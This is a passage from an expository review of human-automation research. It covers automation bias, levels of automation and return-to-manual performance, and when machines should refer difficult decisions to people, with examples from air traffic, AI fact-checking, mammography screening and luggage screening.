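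Students who had to approve the diagnosis did not always check it properly. Of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to detect the error. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of the 11 looked at the readings without taking them in. In a follow-up with 88 more students, they stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked what each student had seen. Some of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked too little, some had looked at the readings without taking them in, and others had noticed the contradiction but trusted the aid anyway. Earlier failures of the aid affected students' behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

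Even with this much automation bias, an aid can raise average accuracy. In the first experiment, a correct diagnosis from the aid raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with working by hand, and a wrong one lowered it by about 36. At those rates, the aid would raise average accuracy if it was wrong less than one time in five. But if accepting a wrong diagnosis did ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the aid would be worth using only if it was wrong less than about one time in forty.

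An aid can also change how quickly people respond to their other tasks. The students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute, and those with the most automated aid improved at this as soon as they got it. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots tracked a target more accurately with partial or full automation than by hand, but they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation, which left them the final decision to release a weapon. More automation can free attention for other tasks, but people won't necessarily use it there.

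### After a breakdown

Losing the aid in Manzey's experiment did much less harm than believing it when it was wrong. When they returned to manual work, all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. The only sign of harm was in how well they kept the oxygen level within its limits. Students whose aid had left this work to them improved with practice, while those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse. The effect was weak, and it reached statistical significance when the researchers combined the other two groups for comparison.

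This suggests that when a machine does a task for people, they fail to develop the skill for that particular task. All the aided students kept checking diagnoses, so they still practised diagnosing. Only those with the most automated aid stopped practising control of the oxygen.

An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), with essentially the same task, had the opposite result. After the aid broke down, people who had used the most automated version did better than people who had used a less automated one. The most automated version, at level 6, acted unless the person vetoed its plan within a fixed time. Approving quickly could not make it act sooner, so people using it had no reason to hurry, and they spent longer checking its diagnoses. Manzey's most automated aid acted as soon as the student approved, so students could save time by checking less. The experiments differed in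 other ways, and practice had a strong effect in the earlier one, but the contrast suggests that more automation can encourage more checking if the person gains nothing by approving early.

### Combining 18 experiments

Single experiments of this size often disagree. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. They expected more automation to improve performance while it worked and to worsen performance when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

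A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, which measure how large each difference is. Few of the 18 experiments reported them, so the researchers instead ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by performance. Two conditions got the same performance rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance, −1 if it always goes with worse, and 0 if neither pattern is more common.

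Manzey's breakdown result shows how this works. Three aids make three pairs. In two of the pairs, the more automated aid led to worse control of the oxygen, and in the remaining pair the aids tied. With C pairs in which the rankings agree, D pairs in which they disagree, and no ties in the degree of automation, the formula is:

tau = (C − D) / √(all pairs × pairs not tied on performance) = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82

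The meta-analysis gives that value for this experiment. The effect was weak and appeared in only one of three measures, although the value makes it look strong. Tau measures only how consistent the order is, so a significant gap of one second counts as much as a gap of one minute. In an experiment with two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1.

The meta-analysis averaged these values across the experiments that had measured each outcome:

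| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. Its value was positive in 12 of the 16 experiments, zero in three and negative in only one. But routine performance included accuracy in some experiments, and time or the quality of control in others, so +0.51 doesn't show that decisions became both faster and more accurate. The evidence for the two drawbacks is weaker. One-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, gave probabilities of 0.03 for return-to-manual performance and 0.05 for situation awareness. Two-tailed tests would double these figures and put both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

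The meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns under return-to-manual performance, and it treated following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. Manzey's experiment has a value of −0.71 for situation awareness, which is what the formula gives if unaided people do best and all three aids tie. The value reflects the difference between having an aid and having none, and doesn't show that awareness fell as automation increased.

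The best-known conclusion of the meta-analysis is that people are much more vulnerable to failures when a machine takes over some or all of the choice of action than when it only analyses information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. The researchers suggested that choosing actions themselves helps people maintain the awareness they need after a breakdown.

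The −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure return-to-manual performance. Both were by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. One had a value of −1, and the other, the space-capsule experiment, had a value of −0.82. In the space-capsule experiment, students whose aid listed the actions did as well after the breakdown as students whose aid only gave a diagnosis. Performance declined only when the aid also carried out the actions, so the boundary in this experiment is one stage later than in the meta-analysis. The targeting and icing experiments support the earlier boundary, but they tested wrong advice rather than breakdowns.

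### A larger test

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students direct simulated air traffic. Half had an aid that highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and had to decide which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the automation resolved these conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Over 90 minutes, each system missed 6 of 30 conflicts, and the students had to notice and resolve those by hand.

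Students with the more automated system took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they didn't resolve significantly fewer. Students with the less automated system more often reported a conflict where there was none, perhaps partly because their aid also highlighted near misses. With 102 people in each group, the experiment provides much stronger evidence than most of the earlier ones. But it doesn't show where the boundary lies, because the two systems differ by two stages. One helped with the analysis, and the other chose and carried out the action.

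The experiment also didn't measure routine conflict detection or situation awareness, so it tested only part of the lumberjack effect. The automation missed one conflict, gave no sign of it, and went on handling others, so the failure wasn't quite a breakdown or wrong advice. The 12 seconds may therefore include time spent noticing the problem as well as solving it.

The results of Griffiths and colleagues only partly fit the common explanation that people react slowly because they stop paying attention when they have too little to do. More engaged students reacted faster with the more automated system, but students in general were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their recent workload had been above their own average. A 2022 experiment by an overlapping group found that changes in fatigue and trust predicted reaction times with the same automation, but Griffiths and colleagues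 did not find this.

### Do professional operators show the same trade-off?

Students who learn a task in a few hours may react differently from people who have done a job for years. In *Levels of Automation in Human Factors Models for Automation Design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Two involved military personnel, and one of these used a task unrelated to their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

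More automation improved routine performance in one of the four experiments, worsened it in another and had no clear effect in the other two. None showed a loss of situation awareness or return-to-manual performance. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the meta-analysis may support predictions about simple work but offers little evidence about complex work. But the absence of a loss is weak evidence, because only the experiment with controllers measured return-to-manual performance. The summary table also lists only routine performance for the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, so it omits the finding that wrong advice did more harm when the aid was more automated.

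The two critics then published *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), in which licensed nuclear operators followed realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator. They worked either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness was better with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload or on performance when something failed.

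Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant had failed, but the procedure system had not, and a working aid might well help operators deal with a failed valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed a real effect.

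They also questioned the measure of situation awareness. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, but an operator could know that a valve's position was important without knowing whether the valve was open. The operators' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect, and Wickens and colleagues argue that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.

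The strongest objection is that the aid never failed or gave wrong advice, so the experiment gives no information about how operators would handle either. It did test whether a working aid makes operators worse at handling faults in the plant, which matters to the plant's designers. The results showed no sign of this, but with so few crews a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, defend the awareness measure, which had detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. They also describe three other simulator studies that made them doubt the theory, though none of these is a full test of it either:

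- In 1998 a team of experts classified six scenarios by level of automation. When the two researchers later tried to confirm the classification from records of what the automatic equipment had done, they found that almost any classification was possible.
- In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance in failures, on awareness or on workload. Most participants were engineers and not licensed operators, they worked alone, and they didn't have to use the system.
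- In 2009 automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts reviewed 17 probable cases of operators losing touch with the process, but the expected decline in performance was absent. The study varied the displays and staffing, among other things, but apparently not the degree of automation.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a failure of automation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and uses three aviation safety events to challenge narrow ones. The nuclear experiment is evidence against the lumberjack effect if any fault in the larger system counts as a failure, but it is irrelevant if only a fault in the aid itself counts. However, the broad definition would group a stuck valve, which a working aid can help the operator handle, with a wrong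 recommendation, which requires the operator to realise that the aid is the problem.

### Are levels of automation useful to designers?

Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 criticism was a response to Kaber, who had also found the evidence for levels of automation inconsistent. By their account, Kaber wanted to keep the levels and make them more precise, so that they would describe people's behaviour better. He considered them handy and the best guidance human-factors researchers could offer designers, and warned against discarding them without a replacement. He cited the car industry's standard levels of driving automation as evidence of their usefulness.

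Jamieson and Skraaning reply that convenience doesn't justify using a theory that predicts poorly, especially in work where mistakes are dangerous. They doubt that more detail will help, because the underlying concept may be wrong. More precise levels would also require a lot of data on how people perform under the conditions of each new design, and they don't expect anyone to collect it. They think the lack of an alternative is a bad reason to keep a theory that the evidence doesn't support.

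A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration describes several airlines that began with a fixed hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots. The airlines found that the hierarchy didn't match the aircraft, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations. They changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone had found automation levels useful, and nobody said yes.

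These examples are good reasons not to reduce a whole cockpit or control room to a single number. Narrower comparisons are still reasonable, such as the one between an aid that tells pilots where the ice is and one that also tells them what to do. A designer can compare two versions of one function by testing each with correct advice, with wrong advice and with the aid switched off.

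## Why do easy and difficult decisions call for different levels of autonomy?

Most experiments on decision aids report averages over many decisions, but the same aid can be valuable for some decisions and a nuisance for others. Designers often respond by automating the easy decisions and referring the difficult ones to a person. However, "difficult" can mean at least four things, and not all of them are good reasons to refer the decision to a person.

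A decision can be hard for the person, as when two detours look almost identical on the relief truck's cameras and the operator can do little better than guess. It can be hard for the machine, as when the operator knows a bridge is closed but the truck's software has no record of the closure. A wrong choice can also have serious consequences even when the right one is obvious, as when one road is dry and the other leads into a flooded underpass. The operator may also be so busy answering questions from five other trucks that even a simple question gets a slow or careless reply.

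The case for asking a person is stronger when a decision is hard for the machine and weaker when it is hard for the person. High stakes make any difference in accuracy between the two matter more, and a heavy workload means a longer wait for the person's answer.

### Comparing the gain with the wait

Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.02. When the loss from waiting grows at a constant rate like this, Friday's take-back rule implies that the machine should ask only if the person's accuracy exceeds its own by more than the loss from the average wait.

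| Decision | Person's accuracy | Machine's accuracy | Average wait | Gain in accuracy | Cost of the wait | Net effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 minute | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Difficult for the machine | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4 minutes | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| Difficult for both | 0.72 | 0.70 | 4 minutes | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

The machine should decide the easy case alone, because a minute's delay does more harm than the person's slightly better judgement would prevent. When the decision is difficult for the machine but not for the person, the machine should refer it to the person. When it is difficult for both, the machine should decide alone, although it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time, because referring the decision would make it late and almost as likely to be wrong. That error rate may well be unacceptable, in which case the designer needs a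 better-informed person, more data or a safer option, such as sending the truck by a longer route that is already known to be open.

Higher stakes can change these answers. If a wrong decision does five times as much harm and the harm from waiting stays the same, asking is worthwhile in all three cases. Asking becomes worthwhile in the easy case when errors are more than twice as harmful, and in the case that is difficult for both when they are more than four times as harmful. But when a decision is urgent, delay is often very harmful too. If delay also becomes five times as harmful, as it might for an ambulance, the answers in the table stay the same.

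A heavy workload, by contrast, is a reason to give the machine more autonomy. If the person is so busy that an answer takes more than ten minutes on average, the machine should decide even the case that is difficult for the machine but easy for the person.

In these figures, the person's answer replaces the machine's. A person who also sees the machine's recommendation might do better than either alone if the two know different things. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out when this works in theory. People who combined both sources perfectly would always add something, but the model assumes that they treat the AI's advice as independent evidence and so count shared information twice. Under that assumption, an AI above a certain level of capability does better alone than the two do together. If the person and the AI share most of their information, the AI reaches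 that level as soon as it becomes more capable than the person.

### Easy requests hold up difficult ones

The person is at least slightly better in all three cases, but sending them every decision delays the difficult ones, because the same person must also handle the easy ones. Suppose a supervisor settles 10 requests an hour on average, and requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The mean time to an answer, in hours, is then 1/(10 − a), where a is the average number of requests arriving per hour. If machines send five difficult requests an hour, an answer takes 12 minutes on average. If they start to send four easy ones as well, the average rises to 60 minutes, for difficult requests as well as easy ones.

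If each minute of waiting takes 0.02 off the value of a decision, an hour's delay takes off 1.20, more than a right decision is worth. Even requests that improve accuracy by 0.20 are worthwhile only up to about four an hour. The best rate is just over two an hour if we include the delay that each request causes to the others.

The formula uses the same handling time for easy and difficult requests. If the four easy requests took a minute each on average, the difficult ones would wait about 13 minutes instead of 60. The easy requests would still wait about eight minutes for a one-minute answer, losing 0.16 to gain 0.01. The harm therefore depends on how much of the supervisor's time the easy requests take, including the time needed to refocus for each one.

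The queue-aware rule in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* allows for this congestion but assumes that the experts are always right. In that model, an expert would do much better whenever the machine's confidence is low, so no decision is difficult for both.

### Aids for easy and difficult judgements

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested how a task's difficulty for a person affects their use of an aid. Thirty-six university students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse. Of the four shapes, the two in the middle of the range were difficult to judge. An avatar above the shape suggested an answer. One avatar was right 82 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, no better than chance. Each student made 400 judgements with each avatar and 400 without one, in separate sessions. They had two seconds for each judgement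 and learned afterwards whether they were right.

The researchers analysed results from 32 of the students. They excluded four who were right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes, reasoning that these students weren't engaging with the task. But people with a strong automation bias would behave the same way, so the results may understate the harm from wrong advice.

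Neither aid made students faster, and they were significantly slower with the coin-toss aid than with no aid. With the better aid, their average time for a correct answer was within a millisecond of their unaided time on difficult shapes and about 15 milliseconds longer on easy ones. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. When the better aid gave wrong advice, students were 77 milliseconds slower on difficult shapes and 50 milliseconds slower on easy ones than when it gave right advice.

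The effects on accuracy were also small. On difficult shapes, students scored about 1 percentage point higher with the better aid than without an aid, and about 2 points higher than with the coin-toss aid. Only the 2-point difference was statistically significant, and only barely. On easy shapes, the better aid made no clear difference. Whether a particular piece of advice was right mattered more. Students were 8 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice on difficult shapes, and 4 points more accurate on easy ones. With the coin-toss aid, accuracy hardly depended on the advice, which suggests that students largely ignored it.

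Average times can hide a change in the pattern of responses, such as an aid that speeds up quick answers and slows down others. Zhang and colleagues therefore also calculated a capacity coefficient, which compares the whole distribution of response times with and without the aid. If F(t) is the share of answers that people have given by time t, the coefficient is

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid

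Suppose that after 600 milliseconds students have answered 50 per cent of the items without an aid and 60 per cent with one. The coefficient is then −0.69 divided by −0.51, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means that the aid makes people more efficient, a value of 1 means that it makes no difference, and a value below 1 means that dealing with the aid slows them down.

The coefficient, summarized over all response times, did not differ from the no-change baseline in six of the eight combinations of aid, difficulty, and right or wrong advice. In the other two, wrong advice on easy shapes from either aid made people less efficient. Efficiency was higher on difficult shapes than on easy ones, and higher with right advice than with wrong. Right advice on difficult shapes therefore improved accuracy a little without slowing people down, but it did not speed up processing. The aids were least useful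 on easy shapes, where students could see the answer for themselves and had to deal with an unnecessary suggestion.

In a second experiment, another 36 students did the same task with the two aids and the unaided trials in random order. The better aid now clearly improved accuracy on difficult shapes and still made no difference on easy ones, but students were slower with either aid than without one. Wrong advice reduced efficiency on both easy and difficult shapes, and efficiency no longer depended on difficulty. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students couldn't form a stable expectation of an aid that changed from one trial to the next, so they judged each suggestion separately. The paper's statistics show that students were faster and more accurate with the better aid than with the coin-toss aid, which contradicts its statement that the aid's reliability had no significant effect on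 speed or accuracy when the aids were mixed.

### When the usual rule is backwards

Mahoney and Houpt (2019), in *Effects of Decision Type and Aid Accuracy on User Performance*, independently varied the difficulty of a task and the accuracy of an automated aid. Students sorted short bars from long ones, and the bar lengths varied more in the difficult version. The aid was right either 80 or 95 per cent of the time. In some conditions, students saw the aid's recommendation and then chose an answer themselves, as at level 4 of the automation scale. In others, they could only agree or disagree with the recommendation, which the researchers treated as level 5. The table gives mean accuracy and median response time for the 44 students in the analysis.

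| Condition | Easy bars | Difficult bars |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 84.8%, 639 ms | 75.8%, 652 ms |
| Student chooses, 80 per cent aid | 85.3%, 657 ms | 78.7%, 692 ms |
| Student agrees or disagrees, 80 per cent aid | 82.7%, 811 ms | 77.5%, 834 ms |
| Student chooses, 95 per cent aid | 91.4%, 669 ms | 86.5%, 693 ms |
| Student agrees or disagrees, 95 per cent aid | 93.0%, 657 ms | 89.3%, 657 ms |

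Both aids helped more with the difficult bars. When students chose for themselves, the more accurate aid added nearly 11 percentage points on difficult bars and fewer than 7 on easy ones. The 80 per cent aid added about 3 points on difficult bars and almost nothing on easy ones.

Without an aid, students were more accurate than the 80 per cent aid on easy bars and less accurate on difficult ones. On accuracy alone, people should therefore take the easy bars and the machine the difficult ones, the opposite of the usual rule. This is partly an artefact of the design, because the aid was equally accurate on both kinds of bar, while real machines are often less accurate on some of the same cases that people find difficult. But it shows that difficulty for the person is a poor reason to refer a decision to that person.

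The best level of automation in this experiment depended more on the aid's accuracy than on how hard the bars were to judge. With the 80 per cent aid, students took about 150 milliseconds longer to agree or disagree than to choose directly, and were slightly less accurate. With the 95 per cent aid, agreeing or disagreeing was slightly faster and more accurate, partly because some students agreed almost at once without evaluating the bar.

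Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014), in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, instead varied how demanding the task was. Seventeen participants reassigned military surveillance assets and replanned their routes under low or high demand. They worked either by hand, with an aid that was right 80 per cent of the time, or with a version of the aid that also showed the factors affecting its reliability. According to Mahoney and Houpt's summary, accuracy varied little when demand was low. When demand was high, reliable advice improved accuracy, and imperfect advice did not make it worse than in manual work. The extra information reduced some of the harm from the aid's errors, probably because participants could see when a recommendation was based on doubtful data. But with only 17 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate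 loss of accuracy under high demand.

Other studies disagree about whether automation helps most with difficult work. In the literature that Zhang and colleagues review, Xu and colleagues (2007) found that automation improved performance on difficult tasks, while Bowers and colleagues (1998) found that people solved problems less well with it. Kneeland and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that difficulty affected the benefit, and Yamani and McCarley (2018) found more efficient processing on easier tasks. The findings may conflict partly because the studies treat all difficulty as the same. An aid can improve a difficult decision if it performs better than the person, but it can't help much if the same feature of the task causes both to fail.

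Wickens and Dixon (2007) concluded that automation may do more harm than good once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. This common rule of thumb can only be an average. An aid that is right 75 per cent of the time is of little use to someone who would be right 98 per cent of the time alone, but it could be valuable to someone who would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

### Why people misjudge when to accept help

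Even if a designer knows which decisions a machine handles better, its users may not accept its help with them. Users judge the machine partly by its mistakes, and they can see the mistakes it makes on easy items. In *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust* (2006), Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people look for targets with an automated aid. For some people, the aid made mistakes only on difficult items, while for others, some or all of its mistakes were on easy ones. People who had seen mistakes on easy items trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult items. They also performed worse overall.

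When a person fails at an easy task, it is reasonable to infer that they would fail at a harder one. Someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do calculus either. But a machine may fail on an item that looks trivial to a person and succeed on one that looks impossible, because different features make an item hard for machines and for people. A camera system confused by a reflection may still be better than the operator at judging distances in the dark.

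*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) provides more direct evidence that people compare the machine's performance with their own. In each of 40 trials, participants tried to recognise an image, received a recommendation, gave a final answer and rated their trust. A correct recommendation increased trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong. A wrong recommendation reduced trust slightly more when the first answer had been right, although the evidence for this was marginal. Failures also changed trust more than successes did, so an aid may need several good recommendations to make up for one visible error.

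Overconfidence also leads people to refuse automated help. Suppose an aid is right 80 per cent of the time on a certain kind of case, and a person is right 70 per cent of the time but believes they are right 85 per cent of the time. Even if they judge the aid's accuracy perfectly, they will keep the decision and lose 10 percentage points of accuracy. Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, cite a 1994 finding by Lee and Moray that people often forgo automation when their confidence in themselves exceeds their trust in it. Zhang and colleagues describe similar results for drivers, who were more likely to ignore automated traffic information in familiar places. They also cite a 2003 route-planning experiment in which people tended to trust their own abilities over the system's.

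Higher stakes can make people less willing to use an automated aid. In a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010), people used an aid more when the researchers labelled a task as difficult, whether or not it was. But when difficult tasks also carried a higher reward, people relied more on themselves. That is a mistake if the aid is better at those tasks, because ignoring better advice does more harm when errors matter more.

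People do not always refuse help out of overconfidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions in teams with AI systems. Alone, they got slightly more than a third of the questions right, while a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The teams got 81.7 per cent right. Only 7.7 per cent of final answers differed from both of the AI answers offered, and even highly confident people kept their own answer only 38.1 per cent of the time. They replaced wrong answers with right ones much more often than the reverse. People may accept help more readily when the questions are clearly too hard for them.

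### Can a machine recognise its own difficult cases?

Automating easy decisions and referring difficult ones to people requires a machine that can distinguish them. The usual method is confidence-based referral, in which the machine makes a decision alone if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise refers it to a person. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the AI model Gemini. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker searched the web and judged whether the sentence was accurate, repeating this up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict. If that share was 62 per cent or lower, people judged the sentence and their majority verdict was used.

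| Sentences | Number | AI correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI unsure | 280 | 61% | 71% |
| All | 1,918 | 88% | 81% |

People also found the sentences the AI found difficult harder than the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's did, so referring those 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, or about 30 more correct verdicts. At the raters' average speed, collecting five or six verdicts on each sentence would take about 60 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold from among those that gave the best result on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones would probably be slightly smaller.

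They then gave people help with the referred sentences. Showing only the AI's search results and the evidence it had selected worked best, raising overall accuracy to 91.3 per cent. With this evidence, people were more accurate when the AI's verdict was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Showing the verdict along with the AI's reasoning or confidence misled people when the verdict was wrong. This is a particular danger after confidence-based referral, because people see only the cases where the AI's verdict is least reliable.

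An imperfect measure of confidence can still be useful, but it can be too weak to meet a strict limit on errors. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) aimed to release as many AI answers as possible without human review while keeping errors among the released answers below 5 per cent. They had one AI model answer questions about financial reports while a stronger model scored each answer and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. The share of correct answers rose from 54 per cent in the first round to 89 per cent in the tenth.

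High scores alone were not enough to automate many questions and keep errors within the limit. Releasing answers that had scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 out of 1 for several rounds in a row automated 77 to 87 per cent of questions, but 5.7 to 8.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. Requiring several perfect scores kept errors within the limit but automated at most 1.3 per cent of questions.

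Cho and Sun instead have experts check a sample of answers first, and adopt a release rule only if the sample gives strong statistical evidence that the rule meets the limit. With 1,000 checks, this method automated an average of 2.5 per cent of new questions. With 5,000, it automated 24 per cent, and 1.2 per cent of the released answers were wrong. The test used corrected benchmark answers in place of live experts. If checking an answer takes as long as answering a question, an organisation would need to process about 20,700 questions before it saved as much expert time as the 5,000 checks took.

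The method helped least with the most difficult questions. On 1,676 of these, the AI was right only a third of the time in the first round. One release rule, which required a single perfect score within ten rounds, had an error rate of 1.5 per cent, well within the error limit. But even 800 checks were not enough to show with the required confidence that the rule met the limit, so every question went to a person. With a limit of 10 per cent, the same number of checks let the AI handle an average of 11 per cent of the questions alone.

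The number of checks needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between a rule's true error rate and the limit, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of checks. In one simulation, 600 checks were enough with a margin of 5 percentage points, but a margin of 1 point required 16,300. A more accurate AI therefore saves expert time by handling more cases and by needing fewer checks to justify its autonomy. A small model with its reasoning switched off wrote the answers, so a stronger one might well do better on both counts.

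Some systems are designed to learn their confidence threshold while they work, without a sample of this kind. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that such a system gets feedback only on the cases it refers, because nobody checks the decisions it makes alone. If early luck makes it overestimate its accuracy on some type of case, it stops referring those cases and the error is never corrected. The paper's solution is to start with a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy, so that it refers more cases until it has enough answers from experts.

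### What happens to the people who get the difficult cases

Some of the largest tests of dividing cases in this way come from breast cancer screening. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 2025 study by Verboom and colleagues, who applied the method to 41,469 past Dutch mammograms. When the AI was confident, it decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram. According to *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, radiologists had to read only 61.9 per cent of the examinations, and the rates of cancer detection and recall were comparable to those of ordinary double reading.

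A 38 per cent reduction in examinations may not reduce work by as much, because the remaining mammograms are the ones the AI classed as uncertain, and they may take longer to read. Verboom told RSNA News, in *AI Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, that further research, ideally a prospective trial, is needed to show how the change affects reading time.

Referred cases aren't always slow, however. In the GEMINI study, published in March 2026 as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms (12.4 per cent) for an additional human look. Radiologists read about 90 per cent of these at least as fast as a routine examination, which takes 59 seconds on average. They dismissed more than half after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI didn't use. With the right information, a person could quickly settle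 cases that were difficult for the machine. Radiologists found 11 cancers through the extra look.

In live screening, dividing cases between radiologists and AI can also affect cancer detection and recalls, as well as workload. In a prospective study that Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations because the AI excluded those it rated as low risk. Cancer detection rose by 15 per cent, but recalls rose by nearly the same proportion. Excluding examinations cannot find additional cancers, so the increase in detection must have come from how radiologists and the AI handled the rest.

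A person who handles only difficult cases may also become worse at them. Easy cases give people practice and a sense of what normal looks like, and Manzey's students failed to improve at the one task that their aid did for them. The fact-checking study also shows the value of practice. When Jain and colleagues tested people from the same pool again, after many had gained experience, average individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The evidence that had helped earlier no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. The best way to divide and support the work had changed because the gap between person and machine had changed.

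One way to track that gap is to send people a random sample of the cases that the machine classifies as easy. The sample would give them practice on ordinary cases and reveal any type of case on which the machine is wrong despite high confidence scores. It would also add to the queue, so a sensible system would send these cases when the person has time to spare. The machine would act on them without waiting for the person's answer, unless an error would be hard to undo.

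## What happens when people must judge a machine's advice quickly?

Referring a difficult case to a person helps only if the person has time to judge it. A machine's advice can save some of that time when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as it often is. On some tasks, however, the person can check an answer only by redoing the whole task.

Suppose a luggage screener is checking an X-ray image with ten areas that take a second each to search, and a knife is equally likely to be in any of them. Without an aid, the screener takes 5.5 seconds on average to find a knife and 10 seconds to be sure that a bag has none. If an aid labels the bag "safe", confirming the label still takes 10 seconds. If it labels the bag "dangerous" without showing where the knife is, checking still takes 5.5 seconds on average when the label is right and 10 when it is wrong. An aid saves much time only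 if it marks a specific area, because the screener can confirm a correct mark in one second.

A baggage screener with a five-second limit can accept the automated aid's label, and will then be right exactly as often as the aid. The screener can also ignore the label and search half the bag, or use the label to decide how much to search. But a screener who searches half of each bag labelled "safe" will find only half of the knives the aid missed. A driver who must suddenly take over from an automated car has even less time to check. Repeated approval prompts can create the same pressure without a deadline, because each careful check delays other work.

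### Five seconds to search a bag

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags. Some had ten seconds per image and others had five. An automated aid gave advice on half of the images and was right 85 per cent of the time. Half of the bags contained a weapon. In every 60 bags, the aid missed one weapon and gave eight false alarms.

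Participants saw the whole image for a fifth of a second and then uncovered it with the mouse, one small rectangle at a time. This let the computer record how much of the image they had inspected, without tracking their eye movements.

| | Ten-second limit | Five-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 83.7% |
| Average time to a correct answer | 4.8 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Share of the image uncovered per second | 11.3% | 14.7% |

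People with less time searched faster, but not fast enough to make up for the shorter limit. They stopped earlier on bags without a weapon, so they declared those bags safe on less evidence. They found about 85 per cent of the weapons, compared with 94 per cent for people who had ten seconds. Some of the extra misses may come from unfinished searches, because a missed deadline counted as "no weapon".

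Hurried participants also concentrated on where a weapon was most likely to be. Seventy per cent of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With five seconds, people were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere, but with ten seconds the location made no difference.

The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it, and had no clear effect on the average response time. The published averages imply that people found about 90 per cent of the weapons either way. However, the share of harmless bags they correctly cleared fell from about 87 to 83 per cent with the aid, probably because of its false alarms.

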